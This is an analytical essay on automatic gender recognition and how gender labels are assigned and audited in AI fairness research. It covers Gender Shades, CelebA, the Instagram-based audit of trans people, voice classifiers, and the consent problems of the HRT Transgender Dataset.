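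In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) asked whether commercial AGR works equally well for people with different skin types. Existing test sets were poorly suited to answering this. The US government had released one of them, IJB-A, as a geographically diverse collection, but only 22 of its 500 public figures (4.4 per cent) were darker-skinned women. Software could misclassify all 22 and still be 95.6 per cent accurate.

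Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations near the light or dark end of the range of skin colour. Official portraits are easy for the software to handle because the sitters cooperate and the pose and lighting vary little.

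Three annotators, including both authors, labelled each person's skin type and gender. For skin type they used the Fitzpatrick scale, six grades that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and a dermatologist made the final decision. The study counts the first three grades as lighter and the other three as darker. The annotators labelled gender as either female or male, based on the person's name, titles such as Ms or Mr, and the photograph.

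In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the percentages of each group that the software misclassified:

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
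| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's service misclassified about 94 of the 271 in the set, but only one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Its overall accuracy of 87.9 per cent does not show this difference.

The paper appears to have swapped the names of two of its measures. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" answers that were wrong. The figures fit a different definition. Women make up 44.6 per cent of the portraits, and the "predictive values" for Face++ are 78.7 per cent for women and 99.3 per cent for men. Weighting them by the size of each group gives

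0.446 × 78.7 + 0.554 × 99.3 = 90.1

which matches the overall accuracy of 90.0 per cent, apart from rounding. The figures that the paper calls true positive rates would give 91.3. The error rates above are therefore the share of each labelled group that the software got wrong, which is also how most people have read them.

Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, which might have explained the result. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, a group that included both skin types and whose portraits were consistent in quality. In this group, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Gender Shades does not attribute the errors to skin colour alone, because skin colour may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

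Mistaken labels could hardly have produced gaps of this size. If IBM's errors on darker-skinned women were errors in the labels, the annotators must have mislabeled a third of these politicians, whose names and titles they knew. The main finding therefore holds under any of the competing views of what gender is. Gender Shades does not record whether any of the politicians are trans, so it can't be used to measure how well the services classify trans people. In a separate test, commercial services did worse on trans people.

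Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that the companies' two labels are a "reductionist view of gender" that leaves out transgender identities, and that no company explained whether its software was meant to classify gender identity or biological sex. They used the same two labels because the services and the older test sets did. Their terms are a little inconsistent. They use "sex labels" to define "gender classes", and say that the labels show whom the annotators perceived as women or men. But a title such as Ms is closer to self-declaration, since a politician usually has some say in it, so the labels mix two reference standards.

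Gender Shades treated race more carefully than gender. Because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, it replaced race with skin type, which is at least partly visible in a photograph. It made no similar replacement for gender, though it could have reported errors by hair length, make-up and facial hair, which might also have shown what the software was responding to.

### Labels that nobody explains

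Even so, these labels were unusually well documented. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) identified 92 image databases mentioned in 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019, and read the documentation for each. They found no information about race or gender in 34 and only summary figures, such as the percentage of women, in another 25. The remaining 33 had a gender label on every image, and 15 of those also had a race label.

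Only four of the 33 databases with gender labels included an explanation of how those labels were assigned, compared with six of the 15 with race labels. Only two databases, the parliamentary portraits and IBM's *Diversity in Faces*, also gave a source for their gender categories. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that database makers consider gender too obvious to need explaining.

Nearly all the databases had two categories. In one, the makers labelled 5 per cent of the faces "unsure". Another, PubFig, had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for women in general. Its makers showed each picture to three paid online workers and kept a label only if all three agreed. Discarding the faces on which people disagreed makes the labels look very reliable. IBM used AGR software to produce one set of its gender labels, so testing a new system against that set means comparing one program's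 predictions with another's.

Undocumented labels may still be correct, but a researcher who finds a gap between "male" and "female" faces cannot say whether it concerns self-declared gender, perceived gender or sex.

The same habits exist in research that doesn't involve faces. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search engines and recommender systems. Of the 73 that used gender as a variable, most treated it as binary, including some that acknowledged it is not.

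### CelebA and its "Male" label

CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Blond Hair", "Smiling", "Attractive" and "Male". There is no "Female" label, so the dataset marks women only with a "no" for "Male". Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, report that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels, how they labeled ambiguous faces or how consistent they were. Since the labels are based on appearance, Park and He treat "Male" as a record of perceived gender.

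Researchers who develop methods for removing bias have nonetheless made CelebA one of their standard tests. It is large, it has a gender label and many other labels on the same picture, and some of these are so strongly correlated that an ordinary classifier easily picks up a bias for the new method to remove. In a typical experiment, a classifier learns to detect blond hair and researchers compare its errors for men and women. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measure the difference as follows:

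gap = max |P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)|

Here Y is the hair label, Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and A is the gender label. The formula gives the largest difference between the genders in how often the classifier makes a particular prediction for people with the same hair label. Jung and colleagues' ordinary classifier was 95.5 per cent accurate but had a gap of 47.1 percentage points. The measure takes A as given, so it cannot detect a mistake in the gender label.

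Once a dataset is a standard test, even researchers who doubt its categories have a reason to keep them, because they need the same labels to show that a new method beats the old ones. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) used CelebA to train a gender classifier that was meant to work equally well across racial groups. It used the gender labels that came with the data and kept gender binary "for the sake of fair comparison" with earlier methods.

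The "Male" label is closely tied to styling. Park and He found a correlation of −0.789 between it and "Wearing Lipstick". Squaring this gives 0.62, so the lipstick label alone accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in the gender label. The correlation doesn't show whether annotators relied on lipstick or most female celebrities wear it. Either way, a method that stops a classifier from using "Male" may mostly stop it from using make-up.

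Park and He mainly studied the "Attractive" label. They sorted the other 39 labels into seven bundles of labels that tended to occur together, and assigned each picture to the bundle it matched best. One bundle combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling. Another combines grey hair, facial hair, a double chin and neckties. In the youthful bundle, annotators had labelled about 75 per cent of the women and 28 per cent of the men attractive. In the older bundle, the figures were 6 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men. Women received the label more often overall, but the difference between the two bundles was much larger for women than for men.

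This comparison is limited because few women fall into the older bundle, which includes the "Male" label. The women and men in it may also have different combinations of features. Park and He repeated the sorting without "Male" and saw a similar pattern, but they don't claim that a woman and a man who were otherwise identical would have received different labels.

Even with that caution, the result is a problem for fairness tests that use "Attractive" as the correct answer, because a classifier that reproduced the annotators' double standard would score well. Park and He trained a classifier that matched the label 79 per cent of the time, and it had learned some of the same associations.

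### Gender in the background

A gender label can also correlate with things unrelated to the person. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied COCO and OpenImages, two widely used collections of everyday scenes. COCO has no gender labels, so they derived labels from its captions, as earlier researchers had done. They then trained classifiers to predict the label from pictures with parts hidden.

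They scored each classifier by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random picture labelled female as more likely to be female than a random picture labelled male. Guessing gives 50 per cent. These are the results for COCO:

| What the classifier could see | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| The person against a black background | 92.7 |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8 |
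| Only the background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| Only the average colour of the picture | 58.0 |

Average colour helps a little to predict the gender label, because many people labelled male are on grassy sports fields, while people labelled female more often appear in close-up. Such cues are a problem for methods that try to make a classifier fair by hiding gender from it. When Meister and colleagues ran one such method, 76.8 per cent of the pixels it removed were in the background, where they might have helped the classifier recognise objects.

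They conclude that gender prediction is close to incoherent, since a model's "female" might mean something like "the sort of person who is holding an umbrella". Their figures don't fully support this. Removing the background lowered the score by less than one point, so the person's appearance is enough for nearly all of the classifier's success. The results show that gender labels are correlated with the scene and that a classifier can still predict them when the person is covered, but not that it relies mostly on the background when it can see the person clearly.

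### What a wrong label does to a measured gap

Suppose a company selects 40 per cent of the women who apply and 60 per cent of the men, a gap of 20 percentage points. A researcher who audits the company has imperfect records, in which a tenth of the people recorded as women are men and a tenth of those recorded as men are women. The recorded selection rates are then

recorded women: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 per cent

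recorded men: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 per cent

The researcher reports a gap of 16 points instead of 20. More generally, if a is the share of recorded women who are men and b is the share of recorded men who are women,

recorded gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

so errors of this kind make discrimination look milder than it is. A larger sample does not remove the error, but a smaller one in which people have also stated their own gender can. From it the researcher can estimate a and b, and dividing 16 by 0.8 gives back the true gap of 20.

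The calculation assumes that label errors are unrelated to selection, so a woman whom the researcher has recorded as a man has the same 40 per cent chance of being selected as other women. That is plausible for a typing mistake, but less plausible when the label and the decision both depend on how a person looks.

This assumption can easily fail in an audit of AGR. If observers label a woman as a man and the software does too, the audit counts the software's answer as correct. Labels based only on appearance would hide many errors like this. The names and titles in *Gender Shades* give some protection against this problem.

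Non-binary people are not counted separately because they are recorded as women or men. If 10 of 1,000 recorded women are non-binary and the company rejects all 10 while selecting 40 per cent of the rest, the recorded rate for women falls only from 40 to 39.6 per cent. A reader could not tell from that figure that the company had rejected every non-binary person in the group.

### When perceived gender is the right measure

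The calculation above treated self-declared gender as the truth and the observers' label as an imperfect measure of it. Some studies should do the reverse, because discrimination often depends on perceived gender. An employer who prefers men usually has not asked applicants their gender and is reacting to a face, a voice or a name.

Suppose this employer selects 40 per cent of the applicants who look like women to him and 60 per cent of those who look like men, whatever their own gender. One in ten self-declared women looks like a man to him, and one in ten self-declared men looks like a woman. He therefore selects 42 per cent of self-declared women and 58 per cent of self-declared men. This time the self-declared labels give a gap of 16 points, which understates how strongly he reacts to appearance, and the observers' labels give the correct gap of 20 points.

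This is a good defence of perceived gender in studies of how people or software respond to appearance. But it requires observers to see roughly what the decision-maker saw and judge it similarly, and it isn't obvious that CelebA's unknown annotators would agree with a particular employer. The defence doesn't cover studies of outcomes, such as whether women in a company earn less than men, because a woman's pay belongs in the women's figures even if strangers take her for a man. Nor does it cover discrimination against someone because an employer has learned that they are trans, which a label of "male" or "female" can't capture.

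Perceived gender also works less well as a label when the software being tested classifies gender. If it is the reference standard for AGR, the audit measures how well the software matches observers' judgments. That may be acceptable for comparing darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned women, but when observers and the software both mistake a woman for a man, the audit counts the software as correct.

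Another argument for using imperfect labels is that people cannot correct a bias they have not measured. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) put this argument in the title of their paper, *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. They interviewed 38 people who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness, and found that many lacked the demographic data they thought they needed to detect bias. They ask when and whether anyone should collect such data, rather than simply recommending that it be made easier to collect.

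*Gender Shades* shows how counting people by gender can be useful. Without the breakdown by gender and skin type, it would have reported only that Microsoft's service was 93.7 per cent accurate overall. According to Park and He, outside audits and the changes companies made afterwards have reduced error rates for darker-skinned women. Even Pinney and colleagues, who criticise the routine use of binary gender, see value in Spotify's audit of how often it recommended female artists.

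This argument supports using a rough label rather than none when the categories fit most of the people a study is about. It also supports using more than two categories. If researchers can't correct what they don't count, any bias against non-binary people will go uncorrected when a dataset leaves them out.

Critics worry that audits of this kind lend authority to the categories they use. Meister and colleagues concede that their own two-output setup "reifies the notion of binary gender and grants it legitimacy". They add that calling their classifier a "gender artifact model" does not change what it is.

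An audit's recommendations can have a similar effect. Buolamwini and Gebru want companies to close the gaps in accuracy, and say they do not focus on consent. A company can do what they ask by selling AGR that classifies darker-skinned women more accurately. Krishnan, for example, cites *Gender Shades* as evidence of bias and responds by building a better binary classifier.

One example does not show how common this is, and none of these studies measured whether reading an audit makes people more willing to accept its categories. If the critics are right, researchers have a reason to explain their labels and to ask whether anyone should sell the software, but that does not make the error rates less accurate.

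### Whether the effect of gender can be isolated

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, have a more basic objection. Many fairness studies treat gender as a trait that a person has, like a shoe size, and try to separate its effect from that of everything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that gender isn't that kind of thing. (They call it "sex", but they mean the social category.)

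Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose causal diagrams are now common in fairness research, draws one arrow from sex to admission and a second path that runs through the choice of department. He regards the first, the direct effect, as the discrimination. One way to calculate it is to hold the department fixed and change only the sex:

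direct effect = P(admitted | do(female, mathematics)) − P(admitted | do(male, mathematics))

The word "do" means that the researcher imagines setting these values, as an experimenter would, instead of observing them.

The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one part of the diagram without changing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for social categories, which they compare to religion. If the Pope's infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, then it is not an effect of being Catholic, and anyone who asks what effects Catholicism would have without its doctrines is asking about a different religion.

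In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman currently means. If that association disappeared, the categories would change too. Even if we knew how an admissions office would treat women in that world, we might still not know whether it discriminates against them now.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that rejecting women is a different kind of wrong from rejecting people with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people for their earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. Rejecting women is especially serious because of the wider pattern in careers, subjects and expectations. Pearl's diagram separates that pattern from sex and treats it as a set of further effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would prefer diagrams that show what makes up a category, so that people can argue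 about which ways of acting on it are unfair.

A defender of causal methods could reply that some experiments change very little. A researcher can send employers identical applications under a man's name and a woman's name, which changes what the employer believes about the applicant without changing the gender categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can vary a feature for an individual, but they deny that this isolates the effect of sex, because whatever the name signals also has a social meaning. That seems right, and it is a serious objection to anyone who wants to say how much of a pay gap is due to gender "itself", but it makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether this employer treats the two applications differently.

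Jung and colleagues also tried to change gender and nothing else, using photographs from CelebA. They altered the apparent sex of the people pictured with image-editing software to check whether a hair-colour classifier's output then changed. They asked five annotators to judge the edits by nine features, including facial hair, the jawline and the Adam's apple, and kept only 230 of 720 pairs. The software also tended to remove make-up when it altered feminine features, so they added make-up to the list, although they say it isn't a sex characteristic. This is the kind of difficulty one would expect from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, though it may only have been a defect in the software.

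One training method reduced the share of pairs with different answers from 10.3 to 2.5 per cent, but it widened the gap between men and women in the original photographs from 47.1 to 51.0 points. Jung and colleagues suggest that the classifier was relying on features such as hair length, which are correlated with sex characteristics but not caused by them. The edited pictures can show whether a beard or a jawline affects a classifier, but not the effect of gender as a whole, because the researchers deliberately left much of what people recognise as gender unchanged.

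Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies to causal claims like these and to the many fairness methods that depend on them. It does not apply to the error rates in *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru counted how often software misclassified people in four groups, and left open whether skin colour, face shape or gender presentation caused the errors.

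## A test of commercial services against self-declared gender

Testing how AGR treats trans people requires photographs of people who have stated their gender. Keyes had called for such an audit, and in 2019 Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker published the first large one, *How Computers See Gender*. They tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on pictures that Instagram users had posted with a gender hashtag. The companies have changed their services since, so the reported rates are historical, but people still quote them.

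### Ten services, two answers

Before the test, Scheuerman and colleagues compared ten commercial services by reading their documentation and submitting stock photographs. Eight had a gender classifier, and all eight classifiers were binary. Seven returned some version of "male" and "female". The eighth, Clarifai, called its feature "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", which comes closer to describing the result as an estimate of perceived gender.

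Microsoft, Face++ and the German company Baseapp gave no probability with their gender classifications, so their customers could not follow ITIF's advice to discard uncertain ones. When services did give probabilities, the choice was sometimes almost arbitrary. Clarifai scored a picture of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that read only the category would have recorded her as female without recording how close the scores were.

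Several companies also sold image labelling, a separate feature that lists what the software detects in a picture. Each label has its own probability, so the probabilities need not sum to one. The picture with the statue received "boy" at 0.91, "girl" at 0.904, "child" at 0.986 and "adult" at 0.893. Labelling avoids a forced choice between genders, but it still involves inferring gender from appearance. Google had no gender classifier, yet its labelling feature applied "lady" to a picture of a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick. Microsoft's classifier identified a muscular trans man as male, while its labels for the same picture included both "man" and "woman".

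The researchers would rather companies label beards, make-up or dresses than gender. A cosmetics firm that looked for make-up would also reach the men who wear it.

### 350 photographs for each hashtag

To choose the hashtags, the researchers asked seven acquaintances, all of them queer, trans or non-binary, for words that people use to describe their gender. They settled on #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender (having no gender), and collected 350 photographs for each, 2,450 in all. They used Instagram's recent posts because its top posts favour celebrities. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face that was at least three-quarters visible, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain the errors.

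"Female" counted as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" for #man and #transman. These are the true positive rates, in per cent:

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 61.7 |
| Clarifai | 95.1 | 98.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| IBM | 98.6 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 71.4 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 99.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 |
| Average | 98.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 70.5 |

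On average, the services misclassified 1.7 per cent of the pictures under #woman and 12.7 per cent of those under #transwoman. The difference was larger for men, with 2.4 per cent misclassified under #man and 29.5 per cent under #transman. These results support Keyes's assumption that software would misclassify trans people more often than others.

The paper contains two slips. For Microsoft on #woman, the table lists 100 correct answers and no errors, while the other entries each add up to 350. This may be a typing mistake, or Microsoft may have been tested on only 100 pictures. If Microsoft had done no better than Clarifai, the weakest service on that tag, the average would fall from 98.3 to about 97 per cent. The text also describes Microsoft as the best service on #transman, although the table shows that Clarifai did better. The order of those two services is uncertain, because a rate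 near 70 per cent on 350 photographs has a sampling margin of about five points either way, but the gap between #man and #transman is far too large to be due to chance.

Amazon's and Clarifai's services scored almost the same over trans men and trans women together, at 76.1 and 76.7 per cent, but Amazon's did well on trans women and badly on trans men, while Clarifai's rates for the two groups were nearly equal. Scheuerman and colleagues attribute such differences to training data and suggest that the companies' pictures of men were less varied than their pictures of women. Another possibility is that Amazon's software tended to label borderline faces "female". In that case, a different threshold would have improved its results for trans men and worsened them for trans women.

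For #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, the researchers set the rate of correct classifications at zero without counting, because neither of the two possible answers could be right. One genderqueer user had announced a "non-binary zone" and asked people not to use "she", but every service classified this person as female.

### Three scores for the same answers

The overall accuracy of the services depends on what counts as correct and on whom the average includes. If each hashtag has equal weight, the averages are:

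self-declared gender, four binary tags: (98.3 + 97.6 + 87.3 + 70.5) / 4 = 88.4 per cent

self-declared gender, all seven tags: (98.3 + 97.6 + 87.3 + 70.5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 7 = 50.5 per cent

sex assigned at birth, four binary tags: (98.3 + 97.6 + 12.7 + 29.5) / 4 = 59.5 per cent

When the reference standard is sex assigned at birth instead of self-declared gender, the software's accuracy falls from 87.3 to 12.7 percent for trans women and from 70.5 to 29.5 percent for trans men. The software's answers are the same, but a trans woman classified as female now counts as an error. Using perceived gender as the standard would give another score, but no observers judged the pictures in the study.

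The 59.5 per cent figure is based on the assumption that everyone under #man and #woman is cis. Scheuerman and colleagues warn against this assumption, because many trans men simply call themselves men and many trans women call themselves women. Without it, the average would still be below 61 per cent, even if the trans people under those two tags were exactly the people the software misclassified, so that its labels matched everyone's birth sex.

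The 50.5 per cent average depends heavily on how many non-binary tags the researchers chose. With ten instead of three, the same software would have averaged 25.3 per cent. It is more informative to report the rates for the binary tags and state separately that the software cannot classify non-binary people correctly.

Half of the photographs behind the 88.4 per cent figure carry a trans hashtag, so it does not estimate accuracy among the public. In a population that is 1 per cent trans and 99 per cent cis, with equal numbers of women and men in each group, the average rates in the table imply that the software would agree with self-declared gender 97.8 per cent of the time and with sex assigned at birth 97.2 per cent of the time. For trans people alone, the two figures would be 79 and 21 per cent.

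### Whether the software recognises sex

The four services gave 2,800 answers about pictures under the two trans tags. Only 590 of those answers (21 per cent) matched sex assigned at birth, whereas random guessing would have matched about half. *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, an article on the American news site The College Fix, took the study to mean that the software detects immutable characteristics in the construction of a face, but these figures are evidence against that.

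A defender of the headline could reply that hormones or surgery have changed many trans people's faces. This is plausible, but if it is true, what the software detects is not immutable.

Surgery allows a cleaner test because it changes a person's face but not their birth sex or gender identity. *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a 2023 review of operations that give trans women's faces a more typically female shape, describes neural networks that misclassified about half of the pictures taken before surgery but classified 97 per cent of those taken afterwards as female. The patients had probably sought surgery because people read their faces as male, which may be why the networks did much worse on the earlier pictures than the commercial services did on trans women's Instagram photographs. The review also cites a study in which members of the public misgendered trans women nearly half the time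 before surgery, so the networks may have been measuring perceived gender fairly well.

*Facial Determinants of Artificial Intelligence-Perceived Gender and Age Following Facial Feminization Surgery* also used Amazon's Rekognition to score the results of this surgery, in pictures of 31 trans women that included composites in which only the upper, middle or lower third of the face had changed. Femininity scores rose after surgery. Perceived gender is a sensible standard here because one aim of the operation is for strangers to see the patient as a woman. However, Rekognition's score is only a substitute for asking strangers.

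The software also misclassifies people whose sex is not in dispute. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested Amazon's and Clarifai's services, and each correctly classified 85 per cent of the pictures of men with Down syndrome. For men in the comparison group, Amazon's service correctly classified 94 per cent of the pictures and Clarifai's 97 per cent.

The software does not recognise gender identity either. One trans man in the Instagram sample had posted a shirtless picture showing his chest surgery scars. Amazon's service classified him as female and the others classified him as male. Microsoft's service misclassified a bearded trans man who was holding a syringe, apparently for testosterone, and whose caption said he was back on the hormone. A person who knew what the syringe meant could have worked out his gender from the picture, but the classifier had learned only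 which faces tend to go with which label.

### What a hashtag can establish

The trans hashtags, which people chose to attach to their posts, are much better evidence of gender than an annotator's guess, but weaker evidence than an answer to a direct question. The paper does not describe any check that the person pictured was the poster. More than 41 million posts carried the tag #woman, and some may have come from photographers or shops advertising with a model. In those cases the label reflects how the poster perceived the model, and software that classifies by appearance will tend to produce the same label. This would inflate the 98.3 per cent and exaggerate the gap between #woman and #transwoman.

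Many posts had two or more of the hashtags. A man may use both #man and #transman, and someone who posts under #transwoman may also be non-binary, in which case "female" is not clearly the right answer.

The people who post may also differ from those who don't. Anyone who uses #transman is willing to be publicly known as trans. A trans man whom strangers always take for a man may prefer not to mention that he is trans, and the absence of such men would make the software seem less accurate for trans men than it is. But people who expect strangers to misgender them may avoid posting pictures of their faces, which would have the opposite effect. The study cannot show which effect is larger. The researchers also did not analyse skin tone or ethnicity, so some of the gap in accuracy between cis and trans people could come from other differences between the groups.

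The Instagram users had not agreed to take part. To protect them, Scheuerman and colleagues stored no usernames, paraphrased captions and deleted the photos after the analysis. They also decided not to publish the dataset, in case someone used it for harmful research, so nobody can check the count for Microsoft or run newer software on the same photos.

Later accounts often left out the paper's caveats. CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, a press release from the researchers' university, described the people under #woman and #man as cisgender and said that the systems misclassify trans people more than a third of the time. In the table, only Amazon's error rate for trans men (38 per cent) is above a third, and the average for trans women and trans men together is 21 per cent. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Facial recognition technology struggles to see past gender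 binary* gave 38 per cent as the error rate of all four companies' systems on trans men. *Submission Gender Equality the Digital Space and the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the advocacy organisation GATE, still uses the figures but credits them to *Gender Shades*.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of similar size on the faces of trans or non-binary people in 2025 or 2026. In 2025, Quaresmini and Zanotti still relied on the 2019 rates.

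The closest recent equivalent tests gender inference on the social network X, formerly Twitter, rather than face analysis. X infers a gender from the profile and activity of users who have not given one. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2023 survey in which such users looked up the gender X had assigned them and said whether it was right. It was wrong for 34 of 86 users whom the study classed as non-cisgender (40 per cent). Among 637 cisgender users, 599 said it was right, which leaves about 6 per cent for whom it was wrong. (The paper gives 52 errors in this group, which does not fit its own total.) X's inference was wrong for 13 per cent of women and 7 per cent of men.

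These users judged the answer themselves, which is a more reliable standard than a hashtag. But the sample came from a paid survey site, and 86 people are too few to compare trans women, trans men and non-binary people.

Adding a nonbinary option to the software may do little to fix its automatic score of zero on nonbinary people, because a model may almost never choose that option. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), researchers had a general-purpose vision model label figures in computer-generated pictures as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear". It labelled 332 of 5,675,715 figures "nonbinary". The figures depict nobody in particular, so the labels can't be checked against self-declared gender.

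### Gender from a voice

Software also assigns gender from speech. Rosi and McGettigan (2025) report in *Voice gender diversity* that human listeners rely mainly on pitch and formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. Testosterone at puberty tends to lengthen and thicken the vocal cords, which lowers the voice. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most cis men, many trans men, some trans women and many non-binary people have gone through this. A low voice is therefore better evidence of hormonal history than of gender.

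Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on speech and sex or gender from Interspeech, a speech-technology conference, between 2013 and 2023. Twelve were about AGR. Of all 107, 86 per cent treated gender as binary and 74 per cent did not define it, much as Keyes found in research on faces. In some speech datasets, the gender labels come from listeners or AGR software.

Classifiers can score almost perfectly on voices designed to sound male or female. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025), one classifier labelled every synthetic voice correctly, and another mislabelled fewer than 1 per cent of the male ones. On versions the researchers had made gender-neutral, the first classifier labelled 59 per cent of the originally female voices female and 49 per cent of the originally male voices male, which is close to guessing. The test compared the classifiers'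 answers with the labels on the synthetic voices, so the perfect score does not show how well the first classifier would do on people.

In *Speech After Gender*, Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024) recorded three speakers deliberately altering how masculine or feminine they sounded, and found that gender classifiers were highly sensitive to the changes. As with facial surgery, the classifiers' output could change even though the speaker's gender and birth sex had not.

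Newer models that take speech as input and reply in speech may infer gender more from a speaker's words than from the voice. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested models on synthetic voices saying things that went against the stereotype for their gender. The models inferred gender from what was said and misgendered most of these speakers in all three languages tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to infer gender from a voice in tests for *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026).

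Translation software sometimes has to choose a gender for the speaker. "I am tired", for example, needs a masculine or feminine adjective in Spanish. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a system that can infer the form from the speaker's voice. It can also let the speaker choose between masculine and feminine, the only two options, partly because voice is not a reliable guide for trans people.

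Recordings for a large test of speech-based AGR on trans and non-binary people are very scarce. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) found no speakers under the trans or non-binary labels in Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings that offers both labels. Another dataset, Fairspeech, excludes non-binary speakers because its makers had too few and feared skewed results. The 45 studies that Rosi and McGettigan reviewed averaged 43 speakers, and the largest had 251, of whom 40 were trans or non-binary. Most of the studies that played voices to people examined human perception, not software. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues used recordings of self-identified gender-expansive people in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), but to test speech synthesis.

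*TMASC* (Wong, 2026) reports on questionnaires from 196 transmasculine people, who described their gender in their own words, and recordings from 66 of them. Wong did not test a gender classifier on these, but the measurements suggest that such a test would be difficult. The speakers' mean pitch was 150.7 hertz when measured with one common program and 119.1 with another. Pitch was also only weakly related to how masculine people thought they sounded, and those who called their voices "somewhat male" had a lower average pitch than those who called theirs "very male".

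## Attempts to repair the data

Commercial AGR services misclassified trans people more often than others, and few datasets include trans people at all, which suggests a need for better data. Keyes rejected this remedy in advance, calling a trans-inclusive version of the software "a contradiction in terms" because it would still assign people a gender from outside. But attempts to repair the data differ a good deal in whose pictures they use, who labels them and who makes the final decision.

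### A million frames of 38 people

A team led by the computer scientist Karl Ricanek at the University of North Carolina Wilmington built the HRT (hormone replacement therapy) Transgender Dataset in about 2012. It contains over a million frames from YouTube videos of 38 trans people. In these videos, known as transition timelines, people show and describe how they changed over a year or more on hormones. They usually made the videos for other trans people, who had few other sources of information.

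Ricanek's team worked on face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, and wanted it to keep working after hormones had changed a face. Such software doesn't have to assign a gender, so the dataset wasn't meant to reduce misgendering. Ricanek said publicly that terrorists might take hormones to cross the US border undetected. Better recognition could help trans travellers when a passport gate fails to match them to an old photograph. It could also help officials track trans people, as one of the technologists interviewed in 2018 feared.

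Journalists began to criticise the dataset in 2017. Keyes and Austin (2022), in *Feeling fixes*, describe how they then audited it. They requested the university's records under state law and received about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017. These contradicted much of what the team had told journalists and people in the videos:

| The team's account | What Keyes and Austin found |
|---|---|
| The videos had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse | None of the videos they could identify had one |
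| The team contacted the people who made the videos | No record of any contact, and a 2015 email acknowledging that the team had no written consent |
| Other researchers received only links to the videos | An online folder containing the complete video files |
| Distribution ended in 2014 | Researchers still obtained access as late as 2017, and the folder was open without a password in April 2021 |

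The university changed computer systems in 2014 and kept only fragments of earlier emails, so a missing record of contact from 2011 or 2012 proves little. The finding about licences covers only the videos that Keyes and Austin could still trace. The 2015 email and the open folder are stronger evidence because they do not depend on lost records. Both auditors are trans and write at length about their anger and suspicion, but a reader can accept these findings without sharing their feelings.

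The emails included 16 requests for the data from 15 institutions in seven countries, and the team had approved them all. The requests came from psychology, marketing and business studies as well as computer vision, and some were for undergraduate projects. In February 2015 Gayathri Mahalingam, who had built the dataset with Ricanek, told him that 13 of the videos had gone offline and that the team could not share those images without permission. She asked whether she could send cropped images to a researcher anyway, and he agreed, so people remained in the dataset even after their videos were taken down.

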